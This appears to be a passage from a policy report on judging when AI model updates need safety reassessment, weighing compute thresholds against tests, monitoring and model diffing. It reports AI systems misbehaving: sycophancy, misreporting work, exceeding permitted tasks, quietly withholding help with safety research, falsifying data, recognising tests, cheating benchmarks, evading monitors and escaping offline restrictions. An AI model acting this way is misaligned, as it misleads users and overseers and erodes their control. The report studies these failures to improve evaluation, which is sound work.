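OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model. According to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, it used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. The table gives percentage scores from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) and includes o3-mini, a smaller "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers.

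| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |

GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o on every test, but the smaller reasoning model did much better than GPT-4.5 in mathematics and in fixing faults. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks" (Fortune, 2025).

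Some of the model's propensities hardly changed. In OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers on 85 percent of a difficult set of requests, compared with 83 percent for GPT-4o, and it resisted known attacks on its refusals about equally well. However, it complied with 31 percent of harmless requests containing images, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o.

The card's first version called GPT-4.5 "not a frontier model" and placed it below o1, o3-mini and OpenAI's "deep research" tool on most tests for severe risks. OpenAI deleted the "frontier" statement hours later, and Fortune could not establish why. The company also reported no significant increase in safety risk compared with existing models.

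However, GPT-4.5 differed more from earlier models on other tests in the same card. In a simulated confidence trick, it persuaded GPT-4o to hand over money in 57 percent of conversations, more often than any other model OpenAI tested. In a game where one model has to trick another into using a secret word, GPT-4.5 won 72 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for deep research, which did worse than GPT-4o. On questions about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment, GPT-4.5 scored 56 percent, 15 points above GPT-4o and 16 points above the average person's 40 percent.

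Whether GPT-4.5 changed in ways that matter for risk depends on which model it is compared with. It added little to the dangers of the best models OpenAI already had, but its gains over GPT-4o in manipulation and virology are what a reassessment should look for. A compute trigger that led to its testing would therefore have worked as intended.

Some people also think that GPT-4.5 improved about as much as expected given its compute. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a conversation reported by The Decoder that the model performed as the company expected after another tenfold increase in compute. The blogger tmychow independently reached a similar view by fitting a trend to eight of Meta's Llama 3 models and extending it to GPT-4.5, which fell on or above the trend.

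### GPT-5: less compute and higher scores

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a harder case for compute criteria. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. On Ho and colleagues' scale, however, GPT-5 scored 2.65 in its "high" setting, 0.56 above GPT-4.5, while GPT-4.5 scored only 0.32 above GPT-4o. Ranking the two releases by growth in compute would have put them in the wrong order.

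Epoch AI attributes the result to a change in how developers use post-training. Until about September 2024, developers used around 100 times more compute to pre-train most language models than to post-train them. Researchers then found ways to train reasoning models that made extra post-training much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training gives the same performance as spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the old kind.

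OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too many experiments and too much time while competitors were catching up. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI was dismayed to find GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic.

OpenAI has not published the compute figures, so the comparison relies on Epoch AI's estimate, which covers only the final training run. The total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. The ranking might also change if a regulator counted the compute of any larger model that generated training examples.

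The mismatch may also be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training compute for reasoning tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1 percent of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months, and further growth would clearly raise the total. For this reason Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. If post-training grows this way, a count of total compute will reflect changes that it did not reflect before, as it already does for Cursor's heavily retrained model.

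Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model from Meta, is a clearer example of extra training compute producing little improvement. Epoch AI notes that it used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but did not clearly outperform the best models from competing developers. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less compute than that.

### What a trend across models implies for one update

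Supporters of compute criteria can reply that these are individual cases and that compute tracks capability well over many models and several years. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for this. It collected scores for 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, and estimated how much of the variation came from compute, release date and developer.

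Compute explained 32 percent of the variation across all the models, and 45 percent among those from major developers. For the top-scoring models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to compute. That range comes from a breakdown of two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and for GPT-4.5 they had to use an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP. Transformer's figures imply about 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, and ten times that would be 10^26, about 40 times lower than the GPT-4.5 estimate. Scaling remained the main driver when the researchers left such estimates out. They also excluded ten reasoning models, and found that progress at the frontier depended less on scale when those models were included.

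The relationship is strong partly because the models differ so much. The best model at the end of the period used almost 5,000 times as much compute as the best one at the start. Updates involve far smaller increases. The table shows what the published trends predict for several increases, if the extra compute goes into more general training. The third column applies Mertens and colleagues' estimate to a model that starts at 50 percent on MMLU-Pro. The last column concerns the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. It combines two formulas from Ho and colleagues, one linking compute to capability and the other linking capability to time horizon.

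| Total compute | Fall in test loss (Kaplan and colleagues) | New exam score (Mertens and colleagues) | Time horizon multiplied by (Ho and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent more | 0.7% | 51.2% | 1.09 |
| One third more | 1.4% | 52.5% | 1.20 |
| Twice as much | 3.4% | 55.9% | 1.5 |
| Ten times as much | 11% | 68.8% | 4.2 |

A tenfold increase in compute is worth investigating by any of these measures, even though it lowers the loss by only 11 percent. An increase of one third would typically raise the exam score by two or three points, which a developer could easily gain or lose through other choices. Mertens and colleagues found that, even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as those at the 10th percentile would have with 41 times as much compute. On the exam, that gap is equivalent to scoring 78 percent rather than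 50 percent.

Two versions of one model would differ less than this, because they share an architecture and most of their training. But an update usually changes the data and training method as well as adding compute, and differences in data and method are among the likely causes of the 41-fold spread. The researchers cannot separate these effects for updates with their data. On the main leaderboard they used, 770 of the entries come from the 211 base models for which they could determine the amount of training data, and a fine-tuned version generally has the same compute figure as its base model. The study therefore gives good evidence about which models are likely to be capable, but almost none about how an extra 10 or 30 percent of compute changes an existing model.

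A one-third trigger will therefore probably flag some updates that turn out to be unremarkable. These false alarms are a small burden overall because few companies make updates of that size. If the original pre-training cost $200 million, as in Epoch AI's illustration, an update at the threshold costs roughly $67 million at the same prices, and a developer that can afford it can also afford several weeks of testing. False alarms become a serious burden only when a regulator lowers the threshold far enough to catch small fine-tunes.

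### Why a fixed compute figure changes its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a threshold in FLOP corresponds to a different level of capability each year. Ho and colleagues estimated the rate in two steps. From three families of Llama models, each trained with a consistent method, they worked out how much capability rises with compute:

*C* = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

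The average value of *k* was 0.168. They then measured how fast *b*, which reflects the quality of the methods, had risen among leading models, and got 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50, depending on which Llama family supplies *k* and on the statistical error. Mertens and colleagues used a different approach and found a slower rate. They estimate that methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times more efficient between early 2023 and late 2024.

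The range matters for the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If methods improve sixfold a year, a developer can match the capability of a 10²⁵ FLOP model two years later with about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP. At fiftyfold, 4 × 10²¹ FLOP would be enough, and at the bottom of the range it would still take 10²⁵. These estimates are too far apart for anyone to choose a correction to the threshold with much confidence.

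It is also not obvious whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that better training methods are a reason to lower it, because smaller runs can then produce capable models. But there are also reasons to raise it, since cheaper computing brings more small firms above the threshold and experience may show that models of that size pose little risk. A threshold that stays the same for years can therefore miss efficient new models and flag large ones that have become ordinary.

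The effect of crossing a relative threshold also changes as training methods improve. Suppose a company modifies a year-old model with methods six times as efficient as the original developer's. It could achieve the effect of one third more compute by adding only one eighteenth (5.6 percent) of the original amount. This is probably an upper limit, because some of the efficiency gains come from better model designs, which the company cannot easily adopt when it starts from existing weights.

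Some gains in capability need no further training. If a model solves a programming problem on 20 percent of attempts and a program can check the answers, letting it try ten times raises the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent, with no change to its weights. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. OpenAI treats its results for GPT-4.5 as a lower bound, since longer runs or different supporting software might bring out abilities that its tests did not.

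## Whether tests catch the changes that matter

A criterion based on measured behavior can capture gains that need no training, which a FLOP count cannot. But it captures only what evaluators measure, so it depends on the quality of their tests. OpenAI released an update in 2025 that had passed its tests, and held back another in 2026 because of its test results.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

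In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. OpenAI explained the failure a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI regarded this as a safety problem, partly because people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

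The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose hypothetically that the main signal rates a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users rate the flattering one 2 points higher. If users' ratings carry 20 percent of the weight, the candid answer scores 0.4 points higher overall (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, so training makes it more likely.

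Before OpenAI released the update, its automatic tests of skills and chat behavior generally looked good, and its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. A small number of real users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI gave the good test and trial results more weight than a few testers' unease and released the update.

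The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured ratings, preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn good ratings, so it would have done well in the trial whether it had become better or just more flattering.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see from early use that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when it used people's feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concludes that OpenAI released the update prematurely, despite publicly promising "rigorous measurement". This criticism is fair, because OpenAI had discussed sycophancy as a risk in GPT-4o for some time.

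A compute threshold would probably not have helped. The update was one of a series of post-training updates, and OpenAI did not proactively announce it because it expected the change to be subtle. But a reviewer who knew that the update rewarded user approval would have had an obvious reason to test for flattery.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company shelved it in late September because internal tests showed more deceptive behavior than in the previous model. The model misreported what it had done in some tests, and it also went beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes used external tools when that was unsafe.

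Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that the same model was better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing a job. A capability profile might therefore have shown only an improvement. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits.

These tests succeeded where earlier ones had failed partly because OpenAI knew what to look for. In July 2026, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built new tests of whether a model stays within its assigned task. After the GPT-4o failure, it had also promised to treat deception and similar behavior as grounds for stopping a release, even when user trials went well.

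In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the new model's system card, which reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. However, the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This resembles one of the faults that had held back GPT-6.1, but OpenAI evidently judged it tolerable. OpenAI had also noticed that the new model was less resistant to some attacks on its refusals, and adjusted how the model refuses high-risk requests.

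Finding one fault through tests gives little indication of how many others they miss. Inc. Russia describes a fault in GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI learned of through complaints, which it began receiving in late August. When people asked for help with AI safety research, the model sometimes dropped workable approaches or cited imaginary obstacles, without admitting that it was holding back. In targeted tests that OpenAI then ran, the model completed 10 percent of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety scenarios, compared with 16 percent in scenarios that measured its basic ability.

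OpenAI found no evidence of deliberate sabotage. It suspected that safety training had accidentally rewarded quiet avoidance, and found a grading tool that scored concealed refusals higher than open ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the same model for sabotage of safety research and found none. Both findings may be correct, but a researcher who trusted the incomplete work would still have been misled.

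### When the questions are skewed

Tests can also suggest a loss of capability that did not happen. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of two OpenAI models in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked each version whether certain numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 percent to 2.4 percent, and many readers took this as proof that the model had become much less capable.

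Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 percent and one that always answered "not prime" would have scored 0. They also tried non-prime numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime." The default guess had changed, but neither version was working out the answer. A test with only non-prime numbers would have made the same change look like an enormous improvement.

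They had a similar objection to the study's programming test, which checked whether GPT-4's answers ran as code without editing but not whether the code was correct. The share that ran had fallen from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June version added formatting marks around its code.

Chen and colleagues later revised the study to use equal numbers of primes and non-primes. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84 to 51 percent. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so the March version may have been doing more than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. But the drop was about a third as large as in the original test. The change in habit was also real, and it could matter to a business whose software relied on receiving bare code. It might reasonably trigger a reassessment, as long as nobody mistakes it for a loss of ability.

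A test built from an older model's failures can make a newer model look safer than the older one when it isn't. One set of attacks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists of prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so the company expected those models to do worse. Suppose that two versions each fail a random 10 percent of 1,000 prompts. If a test were made from the old version's 100 failures, the old version would fail all 100 prompts and the new one would fail about 10, though neither is safer. OpenAI reduced a related problem by taking half of the prompts from an attacking program that it had not used to generate training data.

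### Two tests that rank the models in opposite order

Evaluators can also reach contradictory conclusions from well-made tests of what seems to be the same trait. OpenAI and AISI both tested whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within its assigned task when a cybersecurity problem was too hard, and both compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI gave the models its hardest hacking problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding system, which they had no permission to attack. At maximum effort, Sol made a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4 percent of attempts. Astra never did. (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives 48 percent for Sol.)

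AISI simulated a situation in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. It watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people use. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports rates of 29.2 percent for Astra, 6.3 percent for Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set. In some cases, Astra reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway.

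An evaluator who ran only OpenAI's test would conclude that the new model was safer in this respect, and one who ran only AISI's would conclude the reverse. The wording of the instructions also mattered a great deal. In AISI results that OpenAI published, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

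OpenAI warns that its result covers only two planted services and does not show that Astra would respect every boundary. AISI warns that Astra often considered whether the environment was a simulation, which may have affected its behavior. Despite these limits, the conflicting results suggest that how often a model stays in scope depends on the situation, so a single score could overstate or understate it.

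### How many prompts a comparison needs

Even a well-chosen test needs enough prompts. Suppose an old version gives harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests and a new version to 3 in 1,000. The formula applied earlier to Eprex's rates gives

*n* ≈ 7.84 × (0.001 + 0.003) / (0.003 − 0.001)² = 7,840

Evaluators need about 7,800 prompts per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 3 failures per 1,000 prompts, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. They would expect about 8 failures from the old version and 24 from the new one. With only 1,000 prompts per version, they would expect 1 failure from the old version and 3 from the new one, and their chance of detecting the difference would be at most one in six.

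| Harmful answers, old version | New version | Prompts needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3 in 100 | about 780 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | about 7,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | about 23,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | about 780,000 |

The prompts also have to differ from one another. Evaluators who run 78 prompts 100 times each collect 7,800 answers per version, but answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. If the correlation between them is ρ and each prompt has *m* answers, the effective number of answers is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With *m* = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the 7,800 answers provide about as much information as 720 independent ones. Giving both versions the same prompts recovers some of the lost precision.

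Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. With 40 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87 percent even if the model has not changed. Evaluators can bring that chance back to 5 percent by requiring much stronger evidence from each test, but the comparison in the example then needs about 16,500 prompts per version instead of 7,800.

A model can also pass every trial in a test and still fail often enough to matter. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5 percent when *p* is about 0.003, so 1,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a service that received a million such requests a day would give about 3,000 harmful answers. Ruling out rates above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence would require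 about 300,000 trials without a failure.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

Suppose evaluators send 500 dangerous requests to each version of a model, and the old version fails on 2 and the new one on 5. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from −0.4 to +1.6 percentage points. The data are consistent with a slight improvement and also with a fivefold rise in the failure rate, from 0.4 to 2 percent, so a developer who reports that the update made no difference to safety could be wrong.

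An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that nothing has changed and asks whether the data contradict this. A small test rarely contradicts anything, so a developer who wants to find no change benefits from testing less. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the versions differ by more than some margin, and requires evidence against it:

1. Choose the largest difference that would be too small to matter, before seeing any results.
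2. Test both versions under the same conditions.
3. Calculate the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference.
4. Declare the versions equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin in both directions.

With a margin of 0.5 points, the example fails the equivalence test because its 90 percent interval, about −0.3 to +1.5, extends beyond the margin. The evaluators have shown neither a difference nor equivalence and need more data. Regulators of generic medicines use this method, and usually require the 90 percent interval for the ratio of the generic drug's absorption to the original's to lie between 80 and 125 percent.

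For safety, evaluators may care only about deterioration, so they need to check only the upper end of the interval. If both versions have a true failure rate *p* and the margin is δ, the number of prompts per version is roughly

*n* ≈ 6.18 × 2*p* / δ²

where 6.18 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of passing an unchanged model and at most a 5 percent chance of passing one that is worse by the full margin. For a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a margin of the same size, the result is about 12,400 prompts. Halving the margin quadruples the number to about 49,000.

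Whether the Code of Practice has this problem depends on how signatories read the "negligible" margin of error in its test for "similarly safe or safer" models. If they read it as "no significant difference", a short benchmark makes relief easier to get. If they read it as requiring the margin of error itself to be negligible, they must run enough questions to make it so, which is close to an equivalence test.

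### Models that recognize a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI examined this assumption in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be taking a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. In one training run, the share of cases with such reasoning rose from 2 to 20.6 percent.

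Tests can miss a change between versions if the model recognizes some of them as tests. Suppose neither version misbehaves when it suspects a test. When it doesn't suspect one, the old version misbehaves 2 percent of the time and the new version 3 percent. The old version recognizes 5 percent of tests, so evaluators measure a misbehavior rate of 1.9 percent. The new version recognizes half of them, so evaluators measure 1.5 percent. The model appears to have improved, although it is now 50 percent more likely to misbehave with real users.

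Recent models give grounds for this worry. OpenAI reports that Apollo found reasoning about evaluation in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same effort level, and in 50.6 percent of Astra's samples at maximum effort. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of such misconduct were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because of the model's awareness of evaluation and the short testing period.

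These counts include only test awareness that a model writes down. OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information there. So even if the runs that mention a test are excluded, the model may still have recognized the test in some of the remaining runs.

thezvi offers the most skeptical reading. He expects future Astra models always to recognize evaluations unless OpenAI changes its approach. He also suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized it was being tested on biological threats and, consciously or not, did worse as a result, because OpenAI's high-level tests showed a slight decline while an outside group found large improvements. That is possible, but the two groups used different tests, which can produce sharply contradictory results, as they did for GPT-6 Astra.

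Cheating also makes capability scores hard to interpret. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at anywhere from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, with higher estimates when it counted more of the runs in which the model cheated as successes. The upper figure is at least 24 times the lower one. By the formulas of Ho and colleagues, a developer would need more than 100 times the training compute to lengthen a model's time horizon that much. Changing the scoring rule between versions could therefore produce a far larger apparent change than any ordinary update.

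### Wider tests, staged release and monitoring

Supporters of output criteria can answer that these are reasons to test better. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI added sycophancy to its release tests, planned early trials to get direct feedback from volunteers, and promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight. But testing for a known failure such as sycophancy may not catch the next one, which could be different.

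Evaluators rely less on their own imagination when they use real tasks. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its programming agent. It kept each conversation up to the final turn and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each produce a new ending. Another model simulated the tools, and a monitor rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 means misconduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system.

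Sol received 73 flags at level 3 and Astra received 34, a far larger difference than chance would normally produce. If the flags are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval puts Astra's rate at about 31 to 70 percent of Sol's. Detecting a difference of this size takes roughly 30,000 tasks per version. This exercise was large enough to do that, but many evaluations are too small.

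The simulation was also fairly realistic. When a judge model was shown a real record and a simulated one and asked which was real, it picked Astra's simulated record 42.6 percent of the time. Random guessing would give 50 percent. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of these tasks, much less than in Apollo's tests but more than Sol's 2.8 percent.

Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol, even though it had fewer flags in total. A developer that looked only at the total would miss this. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers.

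A staged release limits the harm from whatever the tests miss. Suppose a serious failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations and a service has 100 million conversations a day. Releasing an update to 1 percent of users would produce about 10 failures on the first day instead of 1,000. This works only if someone recognizes the failures, but the early users of the sycophantic GPT-4o rated it favorably.

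Monitoring can detect misaligned behavior without user complaints. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company now checks all of Astra's external tool use for such behavior, which takes significant computing power. It applies similar monitoring internally. According to Mint, in September 2026 an agent in training got around restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. The monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI has since resumed training its most capable models, but without internet access.

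Monitoring also has weaknesses. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. In another test, just telling Astra that its reasoning was being monitored could lead it to write much less reasoning, which occasionally let it evade monitors that had access only to that reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and it considers the trend serious. Monitoring, like staged release, also begins only after someone has access to the model, so it cannot replace a decision about whether to release it.

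### Comparing the models' internals

Comparing what the two versions compute internally may reveal changes that no test question would bring out. This method, called model diffing, usually compares activations rather than weights. The persona vectors described earlier are one form of it, but they require someone to name a trait first.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found traces of fine-tuning without needing to know what to look for. They gave unrelated text to a model before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, and averaged the difference in its activations over the first few words. When they added this average difference to the model's activations, the model produced text similar to its fine-tuning data. An AI agent that could use the difference identified the purpose of the fine-tuning much better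 than agents that could only question the model.

The method worked on models of 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, but it may not work on ordinary updates. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the trace. Commercial post-training uses broad data, so its traces may be equally faint.

OpenAI researchers applied a related method to emergent misalignment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They broke activations into thousands of recurring patterns, called features, and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning. One corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a model misbehave and weakening it reduced the misbehavior, so the feature was a cause of the misbehavior. They could also restore a misaligned model by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples.

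In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken extended model diffing to models with different designs. Without specifying what to search for, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in a Qwen model and a mechanism for refusing copyrighted material in one of OpenAI's open models. A developer could use such a method when replacing a model with a differently built successor. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's, by contrast, requires the two models to share a structure.

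None of these studies establishes how often model diffing misses a dangerous change. Someone also has to decide which of the differences it finds matter and confirm them by testing the model's behavior. For now, model diffing is most useful for suggesting tests that evaluators would not have thought of. Like persona vectors, it is mostly unavailable to outside evaluators of commercial models.

### What tests cost and how tuning spoils them

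Short tests are cheap. At one cent for each answer and its grading, the comparison that needs 7,800 prompts per version costs about $160. Tests of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, cost much more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000 in total. At that rate of $1.84 per run, a comparison with 7,800 runs per version would cost about $29,000. That is a trivial amount for OpenAI but a significant one for a small firm that adapts someone else's model.

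People's time is often a bigger constraint than computing. METR collected 563 attempts by human experts, totaling more than 1,500 hours, to measure how long its programming and research tasks take a person (Rein, Becker and colleagues, 2025, in *HCAST*). Evaluators can reuse those measurements for later models, but only until the tasks become too easy. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, including two with fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read. The Code of Practice's usual minimum is 20 business days.

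Tests also become less informative when a developer trains on their questions, or on close copies, because scores rise without a matching gain in real use. A developer can inflate a score even without such training by testing many candidates and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on a popular ranking of chatbots before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the best would on average score two standard errors above its true level.

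Models can also exploit a test on their own. Kapoor and colleagues read their agents' records and found that some agents had searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. An evaluator who saw only the final scores might have mistaken this for a gain in ability.

Evaluators can slow this decay by keeping some questions secret and writing new ones for each model. OpenAI built two of its tests of GPT-6 Astra after training had finished. In one, a second model had just blocked a command as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5 percent of runs, and Astra never did. In the other, the model received a warning or was denied access. Astra continued anyway in 19 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for Sol. A developer can train its next model on both tests, deliberately or not, so they provide the strongest evidence the first time the developer uses them.

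When evaluators replace a test, they can't compare a new model's results with an earlier version's unless they run the new test on both. Within three weeks of Astra's release, OpenAI had updated some of its alignment tests and published new results for Astra so that it could compare the next models on the same basis.
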